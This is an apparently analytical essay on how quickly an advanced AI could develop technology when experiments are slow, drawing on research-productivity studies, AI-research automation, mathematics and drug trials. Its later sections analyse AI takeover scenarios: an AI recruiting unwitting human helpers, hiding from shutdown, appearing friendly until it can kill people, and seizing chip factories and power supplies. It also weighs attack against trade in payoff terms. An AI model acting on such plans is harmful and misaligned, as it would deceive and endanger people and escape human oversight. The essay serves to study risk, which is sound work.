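The Wrights used their wind tunnel, in effect, to get solutions to equations that were too hard to solve by hand. A superintelligence could calculate much of this, as aircraft designers do today. The neutron measurements supplied numbers that no one could have derived from the physics of the time. Calculating them from more basic laws is still difficult, and physicists found those laws through other experiments. Similarly, chemists can now estimate how strongly a metal catalyst will hold nitrogen, and so rule out many candidates without testing them, but they do it with quantum mechanics, which Mittasch did not have.

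### Why the number of trials can mislead

These examples are famous inventions that worked, and a different selection might give a different picture. They leave out failed research, where more trials might never have helped. They also leave out ordinary engineering, in which someone calculates the size of a beam, builds the bridge and finds that it stands. Such work is a large part of technology and needs few experiments, but historians have little reason to write about it.

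People also test more when each test takes little time and material. The Wrights could bend a piece of sheet metal into a new wing and measure it the same day, so they had little reason to spend months on a calculation instead. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, nearly all that the United States had, and a full test would have used up the bomb. This gave its designers a strong reason to rely on their calculations, besides the simplicity of the design. The 6,500 catalyst experiments reflect how many tests BASF was willing to pay for, and a better theorist might have needed far fewer.

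All of the theorists were also human. Hertz confirmed Maxwell's theory after more than two decades, but his equipment was simple, and a quicker mind might have thought of the experiment in 1865. Watt's separate condenser came half a century after Newcomen's engine and could probably have come much earlier. Delays like these support Yudkowsky, since people already had what they needed but had not seen what to do with it. The plutonium measurements are better evidence for Kelly, because the scientists knew what they needed to find out but had to wait for a reactor to make the plutonium.

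### Number, length and information

Yudkowsky and Kelly are partly talking about different quantities: the number of experiments, how long each takes, and how much people learn from each result. Greater intelligence could reduce the number of experiments and increase how much people learn from each, but it has much less power over the time an experiment requires for processes such as cell division.

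Suppose exactly one of 2,500 substances is a good catalyst, and a test takes a week and gives a clear yes or no. Testing them one at a time takes about 1,250 tests on average, or 24 years. Each test provides little information, because it will almost certainly fail and a failure rules out only one substance. If chemists could mix half of the candidates together and test the mixture, every result would rule out half of those remaining, which is the most that Yudkowsky's limit allows for a test with two outcomes. They would then need at most 12 tests, or 12 weeks.

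Mixing would have worked badly for Mittasch, because some substances stop a catalyst from working and others help only in combination. A chemist with a good theory could also reduce the number of tests by ruling out most candidates beforehand. With enough money, BASF could have tested all 2,500 candidates at once and finished in a week. That would have taken just as many tests, though, and BASF couldn't have used the results of one to choose the next. The Wrights, for example, discovered the fault in their tail only after they had a wing good enough to turn with.

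None of these plans takes less than a week. Even a perfectly chosen test of whether a catalyst will last five years takes five years. An experimenter might find an earlier sign of wear, or run the catalyst hotter to age it faster, but would then have to show that the shortcut predicts what happens over five years. Kelly raised the same difficulty about simulations.

Preparing for an experiment often takes longer than running it. An implosion takes microseconds, and a model wing can be measured in minutes. The Hiroshima bomb's design was essentially complete by early 1945, but the project then waited months for enough enriched uranium. Better designs for the enrichment plants might have shortened the wait, so intelligence can sometimes save time on preparation even when it cannot speed up the experiment.

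### Falling research productivity

Individual cases cannot show whether invention is getting harder. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) addresses this question by measuring research productivity, defined as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it.

Their best-known example is Moore's law. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, a steady 35% a year. But sustaining that growth took 18 times as many effective researchers in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. At the 2014 level of difficulty, a team of the 1971 size would have raised the number of transistors by only about 2% a year. Under the earlier stopping rule, an agent with only that team and a discount rate of 5% would have stopped research before reaching the 2014 level.

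Other fields show a similar pattern. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, which summarizes this work, reports that yields of major American crops grew by about 1.5% a year from 1969 to 2009, while research on them grew between six- and 24-fold. Across the American economy, research effort has increased 20-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed.

The size of the decline depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues assume that each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021) calculate that if each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold, since chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. They also object that Bloom and colleagues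 use a different definition for medicine, counting years of life saved instead of percentage growth.

Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit, and that their point is about how much research it takes to sustain exponential growth. This seems right for Moore's law, and the amount of research needed is also the more useful measure for the stopping rules, which depend on the growth rate. But the title of their paper then overstates what they measured. An agent that wants a fixed improvement, such as one more hour of battery life, might not find research getting harder.

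Guzey and colleagues also question the figure of 18. Counting only semiconductor research reduces it to eight, as Bloom and colleagues had themselves found. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of that research was for other kinds of device, that the average researcher had become four times less productive as talented people moved into software, and that older companies had become half as efficient. Together these assumptions would turn the decline into an increase. They offer this only to show how uncertain the estimate is, and think it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

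If human research productivity falls because a growing field has to hire less able people, an AI that could copy its best researcher would avoid the problem. Copying would help less if productivity falls because the remaining discoveries are harder to make.

For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues use total factor productivity, the part of economic output not explained by increases in labour and capital. Guzey and colleagues think this is a very poor measure of innovation. Total factor productivity in the United States fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, add that comparing this year's research with this year's growth ignores the delay between them. Research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years and gradually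 goes out of date.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by counting patents. Using records of American companies since 1977, it found that patents per dollar of research had risen, including breakthrough patents. In the late 1970s, a company that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents, and by the 2010s about 40% more. Fort and colleagues suggest that inventions may now benefit other companies less, while Asterisk blames markets that no longer reward the most productive companies.

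Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, because the ideas that matter most for growth may go unpatented. Patent counts also don't measure how far a technology has advanced. Chip makers could be filing more patents per dollar while needing more patents for each doubling of the transistors on a chip, so the two results are compatible. For an agent that wants better chips, the cost of each doubling matters more than the number of patents.

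None of these studies separates the cost of thinking from the cost of experiments. Bloom and colleagues calculate the effective number of researchers by dividing all research spending, including equipment and materials, by a researcher's wage. According to an explanation published by the OECD, the result is not a head count. A machine that costs as much as 100 scientists counts as 100 scientists. If chip companies needed 18 times the effort mainly because their test equipment had become more expensive, a superintelligence that could think for almost nothing would save them little. It would save them much more if most of the money paid people to work out what to try next.

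## How fast AI can do research when experiments are slow

Time divides in the same way as money. Suppose thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, experiments take up the rest, and an AI thinks s times faster than the people it replaces. If the experiments take as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run in sequence.

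A ten-year project with seven years of thinking and three years of experiments has an f of 0.7. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster would finish the thinking in two and a half days, but the experiments would still take three years, so the project would be only about 3.3 times faster. An AI that thought only ten times faster would make the project 2.7 times faster.

A 3.3-fold speedup still matters to an agent deciding whether to do research at all. By the earlier stopping rule, research that raises productivity by 10% a year is worth starting only if more than ten years remain before the deadline. If the same research went 3.3 times faster, productivity would grow by about 33% a year, and the research would be worth starting if more than about three years remained.

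### Changing the experiments

The formula assumes the experiments stay the same, but a faster thinker would plan different ones. Say the three years consist of 36 experiments that take a month each, one after another. An AI might replace 12 of them with simulations, find that better planning makes another 12 unnecessary, and run the remaining 12 three at a time. The experiments would then take four months. If the thinking were done at human speed, it would make up 95% of the project instead of 70%. The AI would finish in a little over four months, 29 times faster than the original ten years. Planning this would take extra thought, but even four times as much thinking would add only about eight days.

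When experiments run side by side, as with BASF's catalysts, none can be designed using the others' results, and any plan takes at least as long as its longest test. If the project also had to end with a two-year safety trial, people would need 12 years and the AI about 28 months, so the AI would be about five times faster instead of 29.

### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), asks what would hold back millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, trained as a scientist and once worked in biology. He lists five factors that limit what more intelligence can achieve:

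- The outside world has its own speed, as Kevin Kelly also argued, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Amodei, like Kelly, gives the example of particle physics.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

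The speed-up formula accounts for slow experiments but not for chaotic systems, where more intelligence helps especially little. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits eventually. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, and physicists might build a bigger accelerator sooner. How much human constraints limit an AI depends on its goals. Amodei assumes an AI that would not want to break laws or harm anyone. For an AI that didn't care about either, the only human constraint would be what people could prevent it from doing.

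Amodei guesses that advanced AI would achieve the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten years. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, but is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten. These views are consistent because running more projects at once increases the number of results without making any project shorter. If every project takes three years, a thousand projects started together could deliver a great many results after three years, but none after one. This works only for discoveries that don't depend on each other, and Amodei thinks many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are like this. It also takes a thousand laboratories, so an agent that saves time this way has to count the extra resources in the cost of research.

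His evidence for a tenfold gain comes from past discoveries. A few researchers make most of the important ones, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Repeated success is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because scientists who succeed once tend to get better laboratories and more money afterwards. The delay with CRISPR is harder to explain without supposing that more or better thinking would have helped.

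### Narayanan and Kapoor on slow adoption

Other delays come after the invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 project with his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, people's early use of those products, and the slower changes that people and organisations make to get the full benefit. For example, language models are a method, and an AI code editor is a product. He warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product will be useful, partly because a system that can do a task may not do it reliably.

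Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for about 40 years after the first power stations opened, because their owners had to redesign whole buildings and ways of working to suit electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous.

Much of this delay comes from other people, who have to hear about a technology, trust it and pay for it. An agent that invented a tool for its own use could skip those steps, but it would still have to rebuild the factory and turn a prototype into something dependable. So the comparison with electricity is a better guide to how fast a society would change than to how fast one agent could improve its own methods. Unlike electric motors, which couldn't help redesign the factories, an AI could also rewrite the software around it.

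### Replacing computing power with thought

In AI research, many experiments consist of training a model in a data centre to see whether an idea works. If more thinking could make up for fewer training runs, AI software could improve very quickly before anyone built more chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists four ways this might happen. Researchers could learn to predict the behaviour of large models from small ones, use better software to run each experiment more efficiently, move to approaches that need less computing, and find some improvements without experiments.

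Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how far labour can replace computing. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which a company raises its computing per researcher when researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of computing. If σ is above one, researchers and computing can largely replace each other, but if it is below one, adding researchers without more computing eventually stops helping.

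Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 for computing in general. Their estimate fell to −0.10 when they assumed instead that progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to a company's largest models. Such experiments become more expensive as the models grow. Their model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is not statistically different from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

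The table covers a hypothetical case in which researchers account for 70% of spending at the start, and AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while computing stays the same.

| Elasticity σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 0.5 | 3.3 times |
| 0.89 | 64 times |
| 1 | 126 times |
| 2.58 | About 560 times |

An elasticity of 0.5 gives the same answer as the speed-up formula, which is a special case of the model that Whitfill and Wu used. The 0.89 comes from one of their checks, in which they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe this result as qualitatively similar to their main estimate, although it is below 1 and the main estimate is above 1. The difference may matter less in practice than it seems, because although research effort has a ceiling at 0.89, under the table's assumptions that ceiling is about 17,000 times the starting level,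 and an AI could improve for a long time before coming near it. At 0.5, the AI would be close to the ceiling almost immediately.

Neither main estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training its models. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant throughout their data, and they warn that the estimate based on it could be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate from the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. This later paper, which Whitfill and Wu coauthored, calls their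 earlier findings inconclusive.

### AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. The figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that the index behind these figures covers 378 task categories, weighted by the staff time spent on each, but that Anthropic has published neither the list nor the individual ratings.

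Even if the 26% figure is correct, it implies a modest gain. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, since Claude presumably also speeds up some of the work that people still lead. It could be smaller if supervising Claude takes much of the time saved or if researchers spend most of their time waiting for training runs.

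In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on complete research projects. They gave the agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agents could not have memorised the answers or found them online. The papers' original authors then judged the results. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can carry out the steps of a project well before it can reliably judge which steps are worth taking.

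Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is improving AI fast enough for progress to keep accelerating without more researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that making AI algorithms 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points to this score, and that the next improvement of that size takes about 2.7 times as much research effort. Progress therefore accelerates only if each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

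Cunningham and colleagues put the actual gain at about 9% per point. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, after Claude's score had risen by 16 points. They think the engineers very probably overestimated. If Claude had only doubled the engineers' productivity, each point would have added about 4%. But the 9% is an average since early 2025, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

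Tadepalli's result is closer to even. In his model, AI has to take over human tasks fast enough, and the amount of research it does per chip has to grow fast enough. If AI took over tasks too slowly, the tasks only people can do would limit the research overall, as slow experiments do in the speed-up formula. If its efficiency grew too slowly, a fixed stock of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. His central estimate is that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability.

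Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. All of these estimates also come from years in which computing grew rapidly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* points out that some improvements bring large gains only at large scale, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models. With a fixed number of chips, research would probably bring smaller returns than it has in the past.

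### Mathematics

Mathematicians usually need no laboratory, so f is close to one and fast thinking should help most in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, sorted into 372 groups of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average selected result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If every problem took that much computing and each group came from a single problem, the model used the equivalent of about 32 hours of ChatGPT Pro per group, including the failures.

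Harder problems can take AI much longer. In September OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports OpenAI's figures of 88 hours to develop the solution and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. Two mathematicians who had worked on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their ideas and said it had spent about $15 million on computing. OpenAI denied the accusations. If it did use their ideas, some of the thinking was done before the 88 hours began.

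OpenAI made its first corrections within a day, withdrawing three manuscripts because of a sign error and revising 14 others, which left 719. Techno-Science reports that about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to a company representative, about half of the results were released without full verification. The independent mathematicians OpenAI consulted have not endorsed the findings. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI did not publish its prompts, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell how much guidance the model had.

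Checking has become the slow step. If an expert needed two weeks for each group of results, checking all 372 groups would take one person about 14 years. Some manuscripts may take longer. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026) summarises an article by the mathematician Melissa Lee, who writes that a senior colleague found one manuscript so unclear that, as a journal referee, he would have rejected it at once.

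Lean can remove much of this work, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, and Lean can't show that a result is new. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but it had found existing solutions in the literature (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

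An agent that only wanted to use a theorem wouldn't care who proved it first, and a computer-checked proof would be enough. But theorems often don't lead directly to technology. Even a correct solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would not tell an engineer how much lift a particular wing produces, which the Wright brothers needed to know.

### Materials and medicine

AlphaFold is an example of AI replacing slow experiments once other people have done enough of them. Biologists often estimate that determining a protein's structure by experiment costs around $100,000 on average. At that price, replacing the roughly 170,000 structures AlphaFold was trained on would cost $17 billion. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, far more than experimenters could have studied. Simulation has raised f enormously for this step in biology. Where no comparable archive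 of experimental results exists, an AI would have to wait for someone to build one, or pay to build it.

Robots can help speed up experiments. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory mixes powders, heats them in furnaces, examines the products with X-rays and chooses what to try next. In 2023 its developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target materials, which they described as new. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the results and concluded in 2024 that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different atoms share the same positions, which the automated analysis had missed. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the work, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do and that a person could analyse the samples more carefully.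 The robots made samples faster, but the automated analysis could not reliably identify them.

Who deserves credit for a discovery can also be unclear. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped find a new enzyme system (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Reuters). A group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, The New York Times). If so, Claude, like AlphaFold, started from years of other people's experiments, and the case gives little idea of how long Claude would have needed without them.

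In medicine, the longest experiments come at the end. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target for treating a disease that scars the lungs and to design a drug for that target. The company says it had a candidate after about 18 months and began testing it in people after about 30 months. Results from an early trial of whether the drug worked, in which 71 patients took it or a placebo for 12 weeks, appeared in 2025, about six years after the project began. If a typical drug takes four years to design and eight to test, cutting the design to 18 months makes the whole process only about 1.26 times faster, and designing it instantly would make the process 1.5 times faster.

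The Covid vaccines are a more extreme case. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine that December. A designer a thousand times faster would have saved about two days. Researchers had done much of the thinking in earlier years, while learning how to make vaccines of this kind.

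Amodei responds that better drugs would shorten trials. He thinks trials are slow largely because most new drugs work only slightly better than existing ones or no treatment, so detecting the difference takes a large study. The number of patients needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish. Greater effectiveness would save much less time in detecting harms that appear only after many years, or in testing treatments for ageing. Amodei notes that even if researchers doubled the human lifespan within a decade, they might not know by then that they had.

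### Which technologies would come early

How soon a technology arrives depends mostly on how long its tests take, how many have to be run one after another, and what has to be built first. The table applies this to several examples. The order of the examples is a judgement, and a new way of testing could change it.

| Technology | Time for one test | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs and algorithms | Seconds to days | Computing, checking |
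| New AI models | Hours to months | Chips, judgement about what to try |
| Catalysts and battery materials | Hours to make, months or years to age | Laboratories, identifying the product |
| Atomically precise manufacturing | Minutes for one reaction | Instruments, long chains of tools |
| Very effective drugs | Weeks to months | Trials in people |
| Treatments for ageing | Years to decades | Waiting for people to age |
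| Solar collectors around the Sun | Years | Construction, heat |

Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect the fastest progress in fields where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics. An agent could make and test new software on a rented server, but it would need equipment or people willing to work for it to develop almost everything further down the table. An agent with a high discount rate might therefore improve its algorithms and leave most other technology alone. Atomically precise manufacturing is the hardest to place in the table, because each test is quick but nobody has yet made the tools a factory would need.

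Progress in software would speed up other technologies mainly through better simulations and plans. It could shorten the design of a new chip factory, for instance, but building and equipping the factory would still take years, at least until robots could do it faster. Distance would cause some of the longest delays. An agent that sent a test probe to Alpha Centauri at half the speed of light would wait almost 13 years to learn whether the probe had arrived safely.

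## Building new technology or using what humans have built

These delays apply to technology that an agent has to develop. Factories, power grids and laboratories already exist, along with people who know how to run them. An agent that can use them may get what it wants sooner than one that sets out to replace them, even if the replacements would eventually work better.

### Make or buy

Companies face the same choice when they decide whether to make a component or buy it. An agent that makes its own technology has to wait for it, and the project may fail, while one that relies on other people's technology has to pay them, and they may refuse to keep supplying it.

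Suppose an agent wants the output of a factory. It can develop its own, which takes ten years and has an 80% chance of success. Or it can immediately rent an equally productive one for 30% of the output, with a 5% chance each year that the owner ends the arrangement and nobody else will deal with the agent. Leaving aside the cost of development, the expected output over T years, counted in years of a factory's full production, is

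own factory: 0.8 × (T − 10)

rented factory: 0.7 × (1 − 0.95^T)/0.05

Over 15 years, the agent can expect 4 years' worth of output from its own factory and 7.5 from the rented one. Over a century, it can expect 72 from its own and only 14 from the rented one, because the owner will almost certainly have refused at some point. The two plans have the same expected output over about 22 years. The table shows how this break-even time changes with the chance of refusal.

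| Chance of refusal each year | Time horizon at which both plans are equally good |
|---|---|
| 0% | 80 years |
| 1% | 37 years |
| 5% | 22 years |
| 20% | 14 years |

If the owner is completely reliable, saving the rent justifies the wait only when the agent has a horizon of at least 80 years. Even a 1% chance that the owner refuses cuts the required horizon by more than half.

The agent can also rent a factory while it develops its own. Over 22 years, this gives it about 16 years' worth of output, compared with about 9.5 from either plan alone. But the calculation assumes that the agent can continue its development work after a refusal, and that the work doesn't provoke one. An owner who learns that a tenant is building a replacement has less reason to cooperate.

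### Three takeover scenarios

Writers who imagine an AI taking control from humans disagree about how much it would need to invent. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI with a reasonable connection to the outside world would easily become overwhelmingly powerful without depending on human infrastructure. His usual example is molecular nanotechnology, which he treats as a lower bound on what such an AI could build.

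Yudkowsky imagines that even this AI would begin by buying from commercial suppliers and using an unwitting human helper to make its first machines, which would then make the rest. The suppliers would have little reason to refuse, because they wouldn't know what they were helping to build. Most of the risk to this plan is technical, since the AI would have to get from a design to working machines with very few trials. Yudkowsky writes that a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive to train an AI on, so it would have to apply abilities it had learned elsewhere.

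In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky considers AIs that are only about as capable as people. He assumes that training the first one takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running a copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could then run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. These copies could earn money, rent more servers and recruit people to own property on their behalf.

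The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario need no new technology at first. People could still unplug the servers, so the AIs would look for places where they were safe from shutdown. From there they might build robots and develop weapons, so the scenario still involves new technology later on.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, describes an AI far more capable than people that still uses them for years. In one of its two endings, the AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, in special zones where governments have waived most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars, and people who have lost their jobs move to the zones for the high pay. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories, and by the end of 2028 they produce a million robots a month. In 2030, when people have become an obstacle to further expansion,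 the AI kills them.

| Scenario | Assumed ability | Technology needed early on | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's *AGI Ruin* | Far above human | Molecular machines or something as powerful | A few goods and services, unknowingly |
| Cold Takes | About human, in huge numbers | None | Servers, money, property |
| *AI 2027* | Far above human | Better robots and factories | Years of labour, investment and official permission |

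The AI in *AI 2027* takes little technical risk because it can improve its factories gradually and learn from each generation. Its plan depends on nobody stopping it while the factories grow. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the AI could move against people as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them. Until then, its need for workers and suppliers protects people but also gives it a reason to appear friendly.

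Scenarios like these show only that something is possible. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole story has about an 11% chance of coming true. Kokotajlo and Lifland present theirs as roughly the most likely single path, but expect human-level AI to arrive somewhat later than it does in the story. Karnofsky asks his readers to assume that AIs would work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why to other essays. But an unlikely story can still have a likely outcome, because many other stories could end the same way.

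### Dependence on chips

Advanced chips are probably the hardest supplies for an AI to replace. Nvidia designs many of the leading AI chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. TSMC prints the finest patterns with machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors inside those machines. In *AI 2027*, TSMC still makes more than 80% of American AI chips in August 2027, which is why some Chinese officials in the story want to act against Taiwan.

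To keep a seized chip factory running, an AI would need very pure chemicals, spare parts, steady electricity and engineers who know how to correct small faults. If it killed or alienated those engineers, it would have to replace their skills at once, including any that nobody had written down. Even with perfect designs for better chips, it would have to make them with existing machines or build new ones.

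An AI that lost its chip suppliers could keep thinking for some time. If a tenth of its remaining chips failed each year, it would have about 35% of them left after ten years. Better software could make up for the loss. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, estimate that AI algorithms currently double in efficiency at least once a year. At one doubling a year, the chips left after ten years would do more than 350 times as much useful work as the full set did. Software would probably improve more slowly, though, without new chips for experiments.

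Electricity is more urgent than new chips. An AI might manage for years without new ones, but a data centre that loses power stops as soon as its batteries and backup generators run out. An AI would therefore have to be able to operate and repair a power supply before it could do without human help.

Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes why sceptics expect AI progress to be slow. In their view, AI gets a little better and automates a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and the additional chips make AI a little better again. Each round has to wait for construction and regulators, so the process takes decades. The *AI 2027* team replies that smarter researchers use computing power more efficiently. That doesn't shorten the time it takes to build a factory, however.

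### Trade as an alternative

An agent that fears its suppliers will refuse to help could try to make them more reliable instead of replacing them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue mainly out of concern for humans that the law could help by giving advanced AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, as corporations already can. At present an AI's owner can shut it down or change its goals, so an AI whose goals differ from its owner's has a reason to resist, and people who expect resistance have a reason to act first.

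Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off at peace than if both attacked. In their example, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. A promise not to attack would be worthless, since nobody would be left to enforce it.

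Courts can enforce small contracts, however. An AI might sell a vaccine for some computing time, then make the same trade again. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, both sides will have gained more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades. Attacking would bring in 5,000 once and end the trade.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if an agent discounts the future heavily enough, no number of exchanges is enough. An agent with a 5% discount rate values a permanent income of 250 a year at 5,000, so it needs about 84 exchanges a year to prefer peace. With one exchange a week, all future trade is worth only 3,120 to it, so it would do better to attack.

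The contracts also don't remove the danger of mutual suspicion. If one side is sure the other will attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. Both sides attacking is therefore still a stable outcome, even when both would gain far more from trade. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful, including a randomised trial in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from people who could not replace their trading partners with robots, as an advanced AI might.

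Trade also requires that humans have something worth buying. They own land, minerals and machines, but Salib and Goldstein accept that trade in resources alone would last only until each resource had gone to whoever valued it most. Long-term trade would have to involve human work. For a time, people may be better than AI at some tasks, such as delicate manual work.

Even an AI that was better than people at everything could have a reason to hire them, because of comparative advantage. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour and charges $300. Alice should hire the accountant, since doing the taxes herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its servers so that it could use every chip to search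 for primes.

This works if the AI is short of chips, which people don't need to live, but not if it is short of energy. Salib and Goldstein point out that in that case the AI would do the maintenance itself, using less energy than a person needs, and would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply.

Comparative advantage ensures only that some price would benefit both sides, and that price may be too low to live on. If a robot could do a day's maintenance with chips and energy worth $2 to the AI, the AI would not pay a person more than $2 for the day. An AI short of chips also has a reason to build chip factories. Once it had enough chips, something else would be scarce, quite possibly energy or land, which people also need.

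Better technology can therefore undermine trade by making human work less valuable to the AI and by making a conflict easier for the AI to win. Salib and Goldstein oppose a right for AIs to improve themselves partly because a sudden gain in ability could change the payoffs. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, losing a useful trading partner would be another possible downside of taking a region's resources.

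### The industrial explosion

An agent that began by using human industry could gradually become independent of it. *The Industrial Explosion*, which Davidson and Hadshar (2025) call a rough research note, describes how factories run by AI might build more and better factories, making physical production grow faster and faster. They expect this growth to start after AI has automated intellectual work, and to be slower at first than the improvement of AI software.

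They divide it into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps by watching through cameras and giving each worker advice. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could increase physical output about tenfold. They multiply a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run organisations and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs. The three gains may overlap, since well-run companies are productive partly because they have good workers. Output would also grow less if the new workers had to share the existing machines.

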